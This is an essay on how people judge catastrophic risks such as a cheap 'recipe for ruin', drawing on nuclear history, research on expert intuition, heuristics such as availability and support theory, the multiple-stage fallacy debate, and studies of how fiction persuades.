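The United States exploded this hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers expected the lithium-6 to turn into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and the lithium-7 to be inert, so they predicted a yield of 6 megatons. In the explosion the lithium-7 also turned into tritium, much faster than they had thought possible, and the yield was 15 megatons. Nielsen notes that the excess alone was about 600 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

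The fallout was also far worse than expected. It reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Nielsen writes that it seriously exposed more than a thousand people and caused many deaths, though the number is disputed. The American government at first denied harming the islanders, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime bomb project, published a paper contradicting it.

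Nielsen knew Stirling Colgate, who had run the test's diagnostic team of 3,000 people. They worked in the same group at Los Alamos in the late 1990s. Nielsen uses the story to show that outstanding scientists can miss a deadly possibility in the material they are working with. The designers assumed the bomb would work but discounted one ingredient. Neither of Clarke's errors describes this well, since nobody was dismissing a bold idea.

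Castle Bravo is limited evidence for recipes for ruin. The designers set out to make an enormous explosion and got a larger one, so the surprise was its size. It also took a rich government to produce. Nuclear physicists had answered a more important question correctly when they calculated in 1946 that a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere. But the test does undermine the reassuring thought that specialists would already know if something in a well-studied material were dangerous.

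### The sceptics who were right

These stories have the same weakness as Nielsen's example of fire: whoever chose them already knew the expert was wrong. People retell Rutherford's remark because Hiroshima showed he was wrong. If he had said in 1933 that nobody would ever run a car on tap water, he would have been right and nobody would quote the remark.

Clarke nevertheless drew a law from his examples: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says that it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Clarke was half joking (he added that in physics "elderly" means over thirty), but he called the law a fact of observation, and he had looked only at cases where experts wrongly dismissed an idea. Suppose that experts have dismissed a thousand ideas and were right about 990 of them. The other ten could fill an entertaining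 book, but its readers wouldn't learn how often the experts had been right.

Perpetual motion is the best-known case of experts correctly dismissing an idea. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. Physicists didn't establish the conservation of energy until about seventy years later, so the academicians couldn't appeal to that law. Inventors have kept trying since then, and every machine has failed.

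Experts who say that something *will* happen also make mistakes. Clarke praises the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon for describing flying machines, self-propelled ships and carriages, and devices for walking on the seabed, all of which now exist. But Bacon also hoped that alchemy would greatly prolong human life.

For feared disasters, the usual example is the population bomb. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. There were famines, but nothing on that scale, although the world's population has more than doubled since. Nielsen, who grew up with this fear, credits urbanization, birth control and better food production and distribution for averting the disaster, and notes that many people now worry about a shrinking population instead. He says people's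 sense of doom about overpopulation resembled today's pessimism about climate and AI. Thomas Malthus's essay on population had raised much the same fear in 1798.

Ehrlich's case also counts against a simple version of Nielsen's theory about expertise. Ehrlich was a biologist, and biologists learn that a population which outgrows its food supply will crash. That lesson was sound for the butterflies he studied, but it left out how people would respond. The economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to cope, and in 1980 he bet Ehrlich that five metals Ehrlich chose would become cheaper over ten years. Simon won, though he would have lost over many other ten-year periods. His understanding of how people adapt was still a better guide to the famines Ehrlich had predicted than Ehrlich's knowledge of nature.

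A fair count would have to start from verdicts that experts recorded before anybody knew the answer, including all the dull ones. Each verdict would also need to be clear enough to score, which is harder than it sounds. Clarke quotes a biographer of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of a mechanical computer, who wrote that the machine would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility for ever. This was a fair claim about what machinists of the time could build but wrong about computers in general, so whoever does the counting has to decide which claim to score.

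Warnings are also hard to score because people act on them. The ozone hole never became the catastrophe many feared, largely because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible, so the warnings about it should not be counted as a false alarm. Ehrlich's famine forecast is easier to score because he said action would come too late.

The count would also need cases that resemble a recipe for ruin. Perpetual motion doesn't resemble one, because a general law forbids it, and neither does population growth, which was slow and visible to everybody. Nobody appears to have made such a count, so we can't learn from the stories on either side how often experts are right when they dismiss an unheard-of danger. Rutherford's and Leahy's mistakes show that experts are sometimes wrong, and even a small error rate would matter with a whole civilization at stake.

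### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives a more general answer to the question of which experts to believe. Klein had spent his career studying experts whose snap judgements were remarkably good, while Kahneman was known for showing how badly intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree but found that they agreed on most points.

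Klein's best-known subjects were the commanders of firefighting crews. Under pressure, they usually thought of only one plan, though he had expected them to compare two. They recognized the kind of fire it was, imagined carrying out the obvious plan, and changed it only if it wouldn't work. Other researchers found that nurses in a unit for newborn babies could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Some of the signs they were using were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

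Kahneman had a very different formative experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt strongly that he knew each man and how he would perform. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. Yet he still felt just as sure about each new candidate, and he named this feeling the illusion of validity.

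Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition becomes trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the signs a person can observe have a stable connection with what happens next, and the person must have a chance to learn those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, and strong players need about ten years to learn the 50,000 to 100,000 patterns that let them see a good move at once. Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. An expert's confidence is no guide to whether their intuition is reliable. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus that expertise in making decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

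An alarmed physicist doesn't meet these conditions. Physicists have learned about many surprising phenomena, but nearly always from people who already knew the answer. They haven't practised judging whether a vague possibility is real and promptly finding out if they were right. Their textbooks also have Clarke's problem, since they are full of surprises that turned out to be true. Few students hear much about N-rays, a new kind of radiation that dozens of French scientists reported after 1903 but that doesn't exist. Someone who learns only the successes will probably overestimate how often a startling idea is right.

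The dismissive expert is no better placed. An economist who has watched society cope with one problem after another has had plenty of feedback, but only about problems society could cope with, so it doesn't show what would happen with a different kind of danger. Leahy's experience with explosives would have helped him judge conventional bombs, but not the atomic bomb. Security specialists probably get the best feedback, because attackers soon show them what they missed. But they learn about systems that people built, often in a hurry, and it isn't clear that nature has flaws in the same sense.

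Feedback on the doomsday question itself would be useless or too late. Years without a catastrophe can't disprove the claim that a recipe for ruin exists, because the recipe may not have been found yet. Only finding one can disprove the claim that none exists, and that discovery may leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

The experts' knowledge is still useful. If somebody proposes a particular reaction, a nuclear physicist can calculate whether it would sustain itself, and that calculation deserves far more trust than the physicist's general feeling about what other dangers might exist. But the doomsday question covers every mechanism at once, including those nobody has thought of.

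In 2025 Nielsen described a long email exchange with an acquaintance he respects enormously. Nielsen's instinct was that the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is probably true, and his acquaintance's was that it is extremely unlikely. Neither could prove their view, because the question was too far from any existing evidence, and Nielsen attributes the difference to their backgrounds. He expects the arrival of superintelligence to show which of them was wrong, and he hopes that he was.

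## How imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Nielsen and his acquaintance had no evidence that could settle the question, so each went by how likely the hypothesis felt. Psychologists have found that when people cannot calculate how likely an event is, they often judge it by how easily they can recall examples or picture it happening. This usually works, because common events are easy to recall. But an event can be easy to picture because it was in a film, or hard to picture because the details are technical, and neither has much to do with how likely it is.

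Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut the *availability heuristic* in 1973. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. More than two thirds chose first place for most of the letters. All five are more common in third place, but words that start with K, like "kitchen", are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, like "make".

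Nobody can recall an example of a recipe for ruin, so anyone who judges one has to imagine it. In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky described a second shortcut, the *simulation heuristic*, in which people imagine how a situation might unfold and judge an outcome by how easily the imagined events lead to it. They used it to explain regret as well as prediction. In one example, two men share a car to the airport, hit a traffic jam and arrive half an hour after both their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, and the other left late, five minutes before they arrived. Of the people asked, 96 per cent thought the man whose flight was delayed would be more upset, although both men had expected to miss their flights and both did. Saving five minutes on the journey is easier to imagine than saving thirty.

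The experiments with children tested judgements about whether an event could happen at all. Most of the experiments on imagining apply less directly to the doomsday question, because they measure how likely people think an event is when everyone already agrees that it could happen.

### An election and an invented disease

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the last championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into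 one of the major end-of-season games. But the two groups did not differ in how many games they predicted it would win, so even the original study partly failed to show the effect.

Researchers before Carroll had found that *explaining* a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and thought this was because people invent causes for an event when they explain it. Carroll asked some of his students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it. Their predictions were no different from those of the students who only imagined it, and he concluded that making an event easier to imagine was enough to make it seem more likely.

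The effect can also change what people do. In an experiment by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982), some homeowners heard about the benefits of cable television and others imagined themselves enjoying it. When the cable company later offered them a subscription, about 20 per cent of the first group and 47 per cent of the second signed up.

In all these cases the event was easy to imagine. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested what happens when an event is hard to imagine. They told 120 students that an illness, which the researchers had made up, was spreading on campus. Half the students read about symptoms that were easy to imagine (low energy, aching muscles and bad headaches), and the rest read about symptoms that were hard to imagine (a vague sense of disorientation,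 a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver). Some students only read the description, while others also imagined a three-week bout of the disease and wrote down what it was like.

Students who imagined symptoms that were easy to picture thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine hard ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were *less* likely to. The second group seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that they wouldn't get the disease, although how easily someone can picture a symptom has no bearing on whether they will get it.

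This result may be the most relevant in this literature to the disagreement Nielsen described, because the same mental process could produce both of his main camps. Suppose two people try to imagine a recipe for ruin. One pictures a frozen sea from a novel, finds it easy, and becomes more worried. The other tries to work out what the teenager would buy and what she would do with it, gets stuck at the first step, and is reassured. Asking both of them to think harder could push them further apart. This remains a conjecture, because the students were judging their own health and nobody has run the experiment with world-ending technology.

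Difficulty in imagining an event can still be evidence that it is unlikely. If a locksmith spends an hour trying to imagine a way into a safe and fails, that is some evidence that the safe is secure, because she knows most of the ways into safes. If a poet or I failed, that would be very little evidence, but the feeling of difficulty may be equally strong in all of us.

### Why it happens, and how reliable the finding is

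In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviews the experiments on imagining and explaining and offers a different account of them. He argues that to imagine or explain an event, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits what they know. This leads them to frame the problem around the event, read ambiguous evidence in its favour, look for more evidence that supports it and neglect the alternatives. Some of the extra confidence remains after they drop the assumption. On this view, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should make them more confident in it.

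Nielsen's oracle may be such a task, because anyone who answers the question about the cheapest possible device by naming a price has briefly supposed that the device exists. Explaining why no recipe could exist should likewise make a person more confident that none could. Koehler's account also suggests that explaining the opposite outcome too would counter the effect, and later experiments found that this often reduces or removes it.

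It is still odd that imagining something should affect belief when people know they are only imagining it. In *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, the philosopher Andrea Rivadulla-Duró points out that imagining winning a piano contest does not incline anyone to believe they have won one. But she thinks mental images, to some extent, implicitly present what they show as real, much as seeing something inclines us to believe it, and that this explains why they affect attitudes and behaviour. If she is right, a person could sincerely say "it's only a story" and still come to find the event more plausible.

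Ariel Levi and John Pryor (1987) had students imagine the outcome of a debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale in the 1984 election campaign. Picturing one candidate winning did little to change their predictions, but thinking of reasons why he would win changed them. This contradicts Carroll's conclusion that explaining adds nothing. If the same holds for a recipe for ruin, a plausible account of how it works would do more to persuade people that one could exist than a vivid picture of the devastation.

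More recent findings are also mixed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, psychologists at Duke University tested whether imagination exercises could correct people's sense of risk. The MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* lists two of their papers from 2021. In one, imagining a personalized scenario raised the perceived risk of infection only for older adults. In the other, people imagined a pandemic scenario, estimated the risk in their own area, and then learned the true figure. Imagining the scenario helped them learn from the correction. So imagining can make a judgement more accurate when somebody can supply the right answer afterwards, but nobody can do that for recipes for ruin.

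In 2018 Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson ran a larger test of the idea that when examples are hard to think of, people take the difficulty as a sign that there are few of them. They combined results from 142 papers, mostly on experiments in which people list either a few examples of something or many. People who have to recall twelve occasions when they were assertive, for instance, tend to conclude that they are not very assertive, because the last few are so hard to find. Weingarten and Hutchinson found a medium-sized effect overall, but the feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of it, and they estimated that selective publication had inflated the effect by up to a third. The mechanism seems real but weaker than the early papers suggested, and it is not the only one involved.

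### Why details make a story more convincing

Adding a detail to a story can only make it less likely to be true, because one more thing has to happen. But details also make a story easier to imagine. People who judge how likely a story is by how easily they can imagine it can therefore rate it as more probable than the same story without the detail. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

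Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that imagining an event makes it seem likelier. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, they had asked 115 professional analysts about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14 per cent for a suspension and 0.47 per cent for both an invasion and a suspension. The second figure should have been no higher than the first, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen.

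They also asked some students at the University of British Columbia how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people, and asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together. Nobody contradicted themselves in either experiment, since each person saw only one version. But the students who read only about a flood apparently didn't think of earthquakes, and the analysts who read only about a diplomatic rupture didn't think of Poland. The longer description gave people a cause, and so a way to picture the event happening.

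The wording of the question makes a large difference. In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 65 per cent of people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent made the error. Counting people makes it obvious that the smaller group is inside the larger one. This remedy is hard to use on a recipe for ruin, because there is only one world and so no set of worlds to count.

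Bostrom's "easy nukes" story is persuasive partly because it is easy to imagine. Szilard's walk, the secret he has to keep and the unemployed physicists who guess it are all believable, and each follows naturally from the last. None of these details is evidence for a black ball, so a reader who finishes the story thinking one is more probable than before has probably been swayed by how believable the details are.

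### Breaking an event into its routes

Tversky and Koehler turned these findings into a general theory. In *Support Theory* (1994), they propose that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. They write the judged probability that description A is true rather than its alternative B as:

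P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A), the support for A, is a non-negative number representing how strong the evidence for A seems to the person judging. It reflects whatever comes to mind, such as memories and reasons, and how easily the person can imagine A. If A and B seem equally well supported, the person gives each a probability of one half.

The theory's main claim is that when people unpack an event, describing it by its separate components or routes, the supports of the parts generally add up to more than the support of the whole under a single name. A general description doesn't remind people of all the ways the event could happen, and naming a route also makes it stand out more.

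Suppose someone's support for "a recipe for ruin exists" is 1 and their support for "none exists" is 9. They will put the chance of a recipe at 1/10, or 10 per cent. Now ask them to consider a biological recipe, a chemical one, a physical one and one of some other kind. If each gets a support of 0.6, the total is 2.4, and the judged probability rises to 2.4/11.4, or 21 per cent. They have learned nothing new about nature. It works just as well in the other direction. If they consider all the things that could stop a recipe from working, and this doubles the support for "none exists" to 18, the chance of a recipe falls to 1/19, about 5 per cent. (The supports are invented, but the arithmetic is the theory's.)

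Tversky and Koehler found the same pattern when students estimated what Americans die of. On average the students attributed 58 per cent of deaths to natural causes, but when they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73 per cent.

Leaving out a possible cause makes it seem less likely. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a "fault tree", a branching diagram of reasons a car might not start, and asked what share of failures each branch would cause. The full tree had six specific branches, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, and a seventh for everything else, to which people attributed about 8 per cent of failures. Other people saw a tree with three of the specific branches missing. Those failures now belonged under "everything else", so its share should have risen to about 47 per cent,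 but people put it at only 14. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. Later researchers objected that some people may have reasonably assigned the missing faults to the remaining branches, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

A list of known dangers to civilization is a fault tree with most of its branches missing. Anyone who checks the list and finds nothing cheap and easy enough for a teenager is likely to give too little weight to the "everything else" branch, which is where a recipe for ruin would be if one existed. In 1930, that branch would have included nuclear weapons.

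Imagining more ways an event could happen can make forecasts worse. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has long studied how well experts predict politics, asked some of them to think through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and of Japan. As he reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), they then gave higher probabilities to so many futures that the total exceeded 1, although only one of those futures could happen. Tetlock had hoped the exercise would open closed minds, but it most affected the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were usually his better forecasters. It could make their forecasts worse because they were good at imagining how each scenario might come about, and so found too many of them plausible.

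This test is useful because nobody has to wait to see what happens. If the probabilities for outcomes that exclude one another add up to more than 1, at least one of them is too high. Someone who has spent a week imagining ways the world could end could spend another imagining ways it could carry on, then check the total.

Unpacking an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that people judge an event less probable when the examples they see are unusual, presumably because these distract them from the common cases. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that showing the probability of each part can have the same effect. They told all 376 participants that everyone had a 58 per cent chance of catching an invented infection from a flea bite, then had them rate how likely this seemed on a slider with no numbers. The average rating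 was 56 out of 100 in the group told that one kind of flea carried the infection. It rose to 61, as support theory predicts, in the group told that seven kinds could carry it. But it fell to 48 in the group that also saw the small probability for each kind, such as 8 per cent.

In another of their experiments, people were told that a medicine caused headaches in 70 per cent of patients through one protein. They thought headaches less likely when they were also told that it caused them in a further 0.001 per cent through another protein. Karmarkar and Kupor think the small numbers prompt people to consider why the event won't happen, and that people then combine those thoughts in a way closer to averaging than adding. So two writers who agree about the danger could leave their readers with opposite impressions if one lists ten routes to disaster and the other lists the same ten with a small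 percentage after each.

### Two sums

A little arithmetic shows how far wrong a single story can lead in either direction. Imagine a story of disaster with five steps: somebody makes a discovery, it becomes public, an angry person reads about it, he gets the materials, and the device works. Each step has a 60 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

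0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.078

or 7.8 per cent. At every point in the story the next step is more likely than not, so a reader may never feel a jolt of disbelief, yet the story as a whole is very unlikely to come true.

Suppose ten different kinds of recipe each have a 2 per cent chance of existing, independently of the others. The chance that none exists is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, so the chance that at least one exists is about 18 per cent. A sceptic who considered them one by one could be right that each is a 1-in-50 long shot and still be wrong to dismiss the possibility that any of them exists.

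Someone who judges by one good story may overestimate how likely that story is but underestimate the overall danger, because they never think of the other nine routes.

Both answers depend heavily on the probabilities assumed. If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance rather than 60, the story's chance rises from 7.8 to 33 per cent. If each of the ten routes has a chance of half a per cent rather than 2, the total falls from 18 to about 5 per cent. Hardly anyone could tell by intuition whether an exotic chemical recipe has a 2 per cent chance of existing or half a per cent. The second calculation also assumes that the routes are independent. If all ten depended on the same undiscovered property of matter, so that either all of them worked or none did, the total would be 2 per cent instead of 18.

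### The dispute over multiplying steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, thinks people should not use the method of the first sum at all, although dividing an alarming story into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying looks like a good way to test it. He calls this the *Multiple stage fallacy*, and his main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. His chance of the nomination on prediction markets was then 75 per cent, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25 per cent at most.

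Yudkowsky objects to the estimates for the later stages, though he doesn't say that 2 per cent was an unreasonable forecast in August. If Trump has already won four times, he is a much stronger candidate than Silver believed, so his chance at the fifth stage should be far above half. In the extreme case of a coin that has either two heads or two tails, with an equal chance of each, the chance of ten heads in a row is one half, because after the first head the others are certain. Multiplying one half by itself ten times would wrongly give less than one in a thousand.

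He sees two other problems. There may be several ways to reach the outcome, in which case not every step on the list is necessary. People also tend to choose middling probabilities because extreme ones sound overconfident, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing more steps.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was a post in which the programmer Jeff Kaufman used the method to estimate his chance of being revived through cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can bring them back to life. Kaufman defended himself in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He wrote that he had estimated each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones had succeeded, as the mathematics requires, and had said so in a footnote. He had also looked for other ways to be revived and thought them too unlikely to matter. He was not a sceptic looking for extra steps,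 since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

Kaufman concedes that it is very hard to imagine having already seen several surprising things happen and to adjust fully. He still thinks the method helps, because people have little else to go on with a large and vague question, and listing the steps makes them notice what could go wrong. He also says that two failures are too few to condemn a method, and the same objection applies to Clarke's collection of mistaken experts. As evidence, he notes that businesses often use this method to estimate how many people will get from one stage of a sale to the next, with fairly good results. But a business sees thousands of customers and soon finds out if its estimates are wrong. Kahneman and Klein would expect good judgement under those conditions, which the doomsday question doesn't meet.

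The argument has since resumed over AI. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog divided the case that superintelligence will destroy or disempower humanity into five stages and multiplied their probabilities to get 2.6 per cent, which he considers alarmingly high. In response to Yudkowsky's objection, he said that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply, and that each of his estimates allowed for the earlier stages. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, answers that saying he allowed for them is not enough to avoid the error. Harms also thinks the five stages leave out other routes to disaster, such as people deliberately misusing an AI that does what they want.

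Harms shows how the same trick can produce alarm. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 gives it a modest-sounding 99 per cent chance of surviving that year and every other. The chance of surviving the whole century is then 37 per cent. Splitting any outcome into steps makes it look unlikely, so a pessimist can use the trick to argue against survival as easily as an optimist can use it to argue against ruin.

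In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, TFD notes that if someone slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes to an event and adds them up, the total will be much too high. People rarely do this sum openly. More often, they say that something could happen in many ways and leave the listener to feel that it must be probable. Someone who says "there are so many possible recipes, one of them must work" is making this argument, which is only as good as the estimates for the separate recipes, and those are usually missing.

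Under Nielsen's conditions, ruin requires that a recipe exists, a machine finds it, the safeguards fail, and somebody has both the wish and the ability to use it. Someone who gives each condition an even chance gets about a 6 per cent chance of ruin. But a recipe for ruin is simple and cheap by definition, so if one exists, a machine is more likely to find it than it would be to find something complicated, it is harder to keep secret, and more people could follow it. Raising the last three chances to 70, 80 and 90 per cent to reflect this gives 25 per cent. All these numbers are made up, and multiplying them doesn't make them more accurate. But they show that two people who agree about whether a recipe exists could still differ fourfold about the danger because one of them overlooked what its existence implies about the other conditions.

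## How fiction and films change beliefs about catastrophe

In the experiments on imagining, people pictured an event for a few minutes at a psychologist's request. Someone who reads a novel about the end of the world may spend ten hours on it by choice, grow fond of the characters and never look for mistakes. Psychologists suspect that this makes a story more persuasive than imagining an event on request. An absorbed reader has little attention left for arguing with the author, and may later remember an idea but forget that it came from a novel.

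### Absorption

Psychologists call absorption in a story *narrative transportation*. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, devised a questionnaire to measure it. Readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, including one about how easily they could put the story out of their minds afterwards, so total scores run from 15 to 105. Most of the experiments used a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a small girl to death in a shopping mall. To check that the questionnaire worked, Green and Brock also wrote a version in which the girl gets the giggles when a clown blows bubbles. Readers averaged 74 for the murder version and 62 for the bubbles version.

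In the first main experiment, 97 students read about the murder and then estimated, among other things, how often somebody dies in a stabbing at an Ohio mall. The half who were more absorbed in the story thought such violence was more common than the other half did. The gap was modest, about one point on two eight-point questions combined. But the story described only one stabbing, so it gave no information about how common stabbings are.

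Half the students read the story laid out as a newspaper report, and the other half read it as a short story from a fiction magazine. The format made no difference to how absorbed they were and hardly any to what they believed afterwards. Among students who later remembered the label correctly, those who took the story for fiction thought violence was more common than those who took it for news did. Knowing that a story is invented may protect readers from its influence less than people assume.

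Green and Brock tested whether people who already think malls are dangerous find the story more gripping. They asked 50 students for their views at least five weeks before the students read it, and those views did not predict how absorbed the students became. In a later experiment with 258 people, they used reading instructions to make some readers less absorbed, and those readers agreed less with what the story implied. This is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, although instructions that spoil a story may also make people take in less of it.

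The evidence that absorbed readers argue less with a story is weaker. In an experiment with 69 people, the more absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the story, but noticing false notes also makes it hard to stay absorbed, so it is unclear which caused which. In their review of later research, Green and Appel (2024) list reduced resistance to persuasion as a possible result of transportation into a story.

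If they are right, it matters for stories about recipes for ruin, because such stories usually depend entirely on one doubtful technical step. To work out whether ice-nine could really be stable, a reader of *Cat's Cradle* has to stop following the story for a while, and most readers would rather find out what happens next.

### Facts learned from fiction

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories that contained true and false claims about the real world, and then a general knowledge test. People used both the true and the false claims in their answers, and used them more if they had read the stories repeatedly. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but reading a claim also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when it was a wrong answer that people rarely give otherwise.

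Warning readers that a story contains errors doesn't seem to help much. In *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006), students who got this warning relied on the stories as heavily as those who didn't. Students relied on the stories less, though still somewhat, when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error. For *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors* (2011), Eslick, Fazio and Marsh printed the doubtful phrases in red so that readers only had to judge them, not find them, but this made readers more likely to repeat the errors later.

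These errors were incidental details that nobody had much reason to question, but a world-ending device in a novel is central to the plot, and readers know the author made it up. Few people finish *Cat's Cradle* believing in ice-nine. They may be more likely to absorb the story's background assumptions, such as that one clever person working alone could make such a substance, or that a government laboratory would lose track of it.

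False beliefs picked up from fiction can grow stronger with time. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, had 81 people in Cologne read either a 19-page story about a kidnapping or an unrelated story. The characters in the kidnapping story make 16 factual claims, half of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Some participants rated these claims immediately, and the rest two weeks later. Compared with readers of the unrelated story, people who had read false claims were 0.34 points closer to accepting them on a nine-point scale when asked immediately, and 0.61 points closer after two weeks.

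Appel and Richter propose that readers at first discount a claim because they know it comes from fiction, then forget the source but remember the claim. Psychologists call such a delayed increase a *sleeper effect*. But Appel and Richter assumed the forgetting and did not test it, and the evidence for the increase is weaker than their title suggests. The rise from 0.34 to 0.61 is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Their statistically significant result is that the gap between true and false claims widened, partly because agreement with the true claims rose slightly. Still, the false beliefs had not gone away after two weeks.

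### How large the effects are

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it estimates the size of an effect better than any one of them. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined 37 sets of results on beliefs, from 7,376 people. The correlation between receiving a story and holding beliefs that agree with it was 0.17, so the story accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in what people believed. If we randomly paired people who had received the story with people who hadn't, the person who had received it would agree with it more in roughly 60 out of 100 pairs, compared with 50 if the story had no effect.

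Some of that effect comes from the information in a story rather than the storytelling. To separate the two, Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, looked only at studies that compared a story with a plain message, such as a brochure. Across 14 studies, the story's advantage averaged 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 later. By the same calculation, if one person got the story and another got the plain message, the one who got the story would be more persuaded in only 54 or 55 of 100 such pairs.

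This small advantage was in people's attitudes and intentions. For beliefs, Oschatz and Marker found no significant difference between stories and plain messages at either time. Whether a recipe for ruin is possible is a matter of belief, so this finding weakens the case that the story form itself convinces people that one is. A plain article making the same claims might work about as well, if people read it.

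Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage of stories lasts but doesn't grow. The follow-ups came 62 days later on average, and 180 days at most. Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage shrank by 0.002 for each extra day, which they described as close to zero. At that rate, however, an advantage of 0.16 would disappear in 80 days. With only 14 studies, it is uncertain whether the advantage lasts or declines.

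It is also unclear whether films persuade better than print. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, combined 25 studies and found a very small overall effect, a correlation of 0.063. The effect was statistically significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. In Oschatz and Marker's studies, however, printed stories had the larger average effect immediately afterwards, though the difference could have been due to chance.

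*The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment*, a newer meta-analysis, covers popular films and programmes as well as stories written to educate. It suggests that entertainment has sizeable effects that are still apparent weeks later, but that stories may be only slightly more persuasive than plain messages.

Little of this research is about catastrophe. All but two of Oschatz and Marker's studies concerned health, and each tested a single exposure to a single story. Somebody who grew up watching disaster films has seen dozens, and researchers can't randomly assign children to years of watching or avoiding them. The total effect could be much larger than these figures, or the later films might add almost nothing to the effect of the first.

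### Films about catastrophe

Researchers have also studied how particular disaster films affected their audiences. A film can make people worry more about a disaster without making them think it is more likely, and it can do either without changing what they want their government to do.

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear attack destroys Kansas City and the people of nearby Lawrence sicken and die. Supporters and opponents of nuclear disarmament both expected it to change public opinion. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University interviewed people by telephone before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in how likely they thought nuclear war was or in the arms policies they favoured. But Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak reported in *The Day After: The Impact of a Media Event* (1985)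 that viewers thought more about nuclear war and gave themselves a lower chance of surviving one.

Americans in 1983 already knew that nuclear war was possible and that it would be terrible, so the film could do little to change either belief. They had also heard the policy arguments many times. President Reagan saw the film at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He took it as a reason to maintain a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

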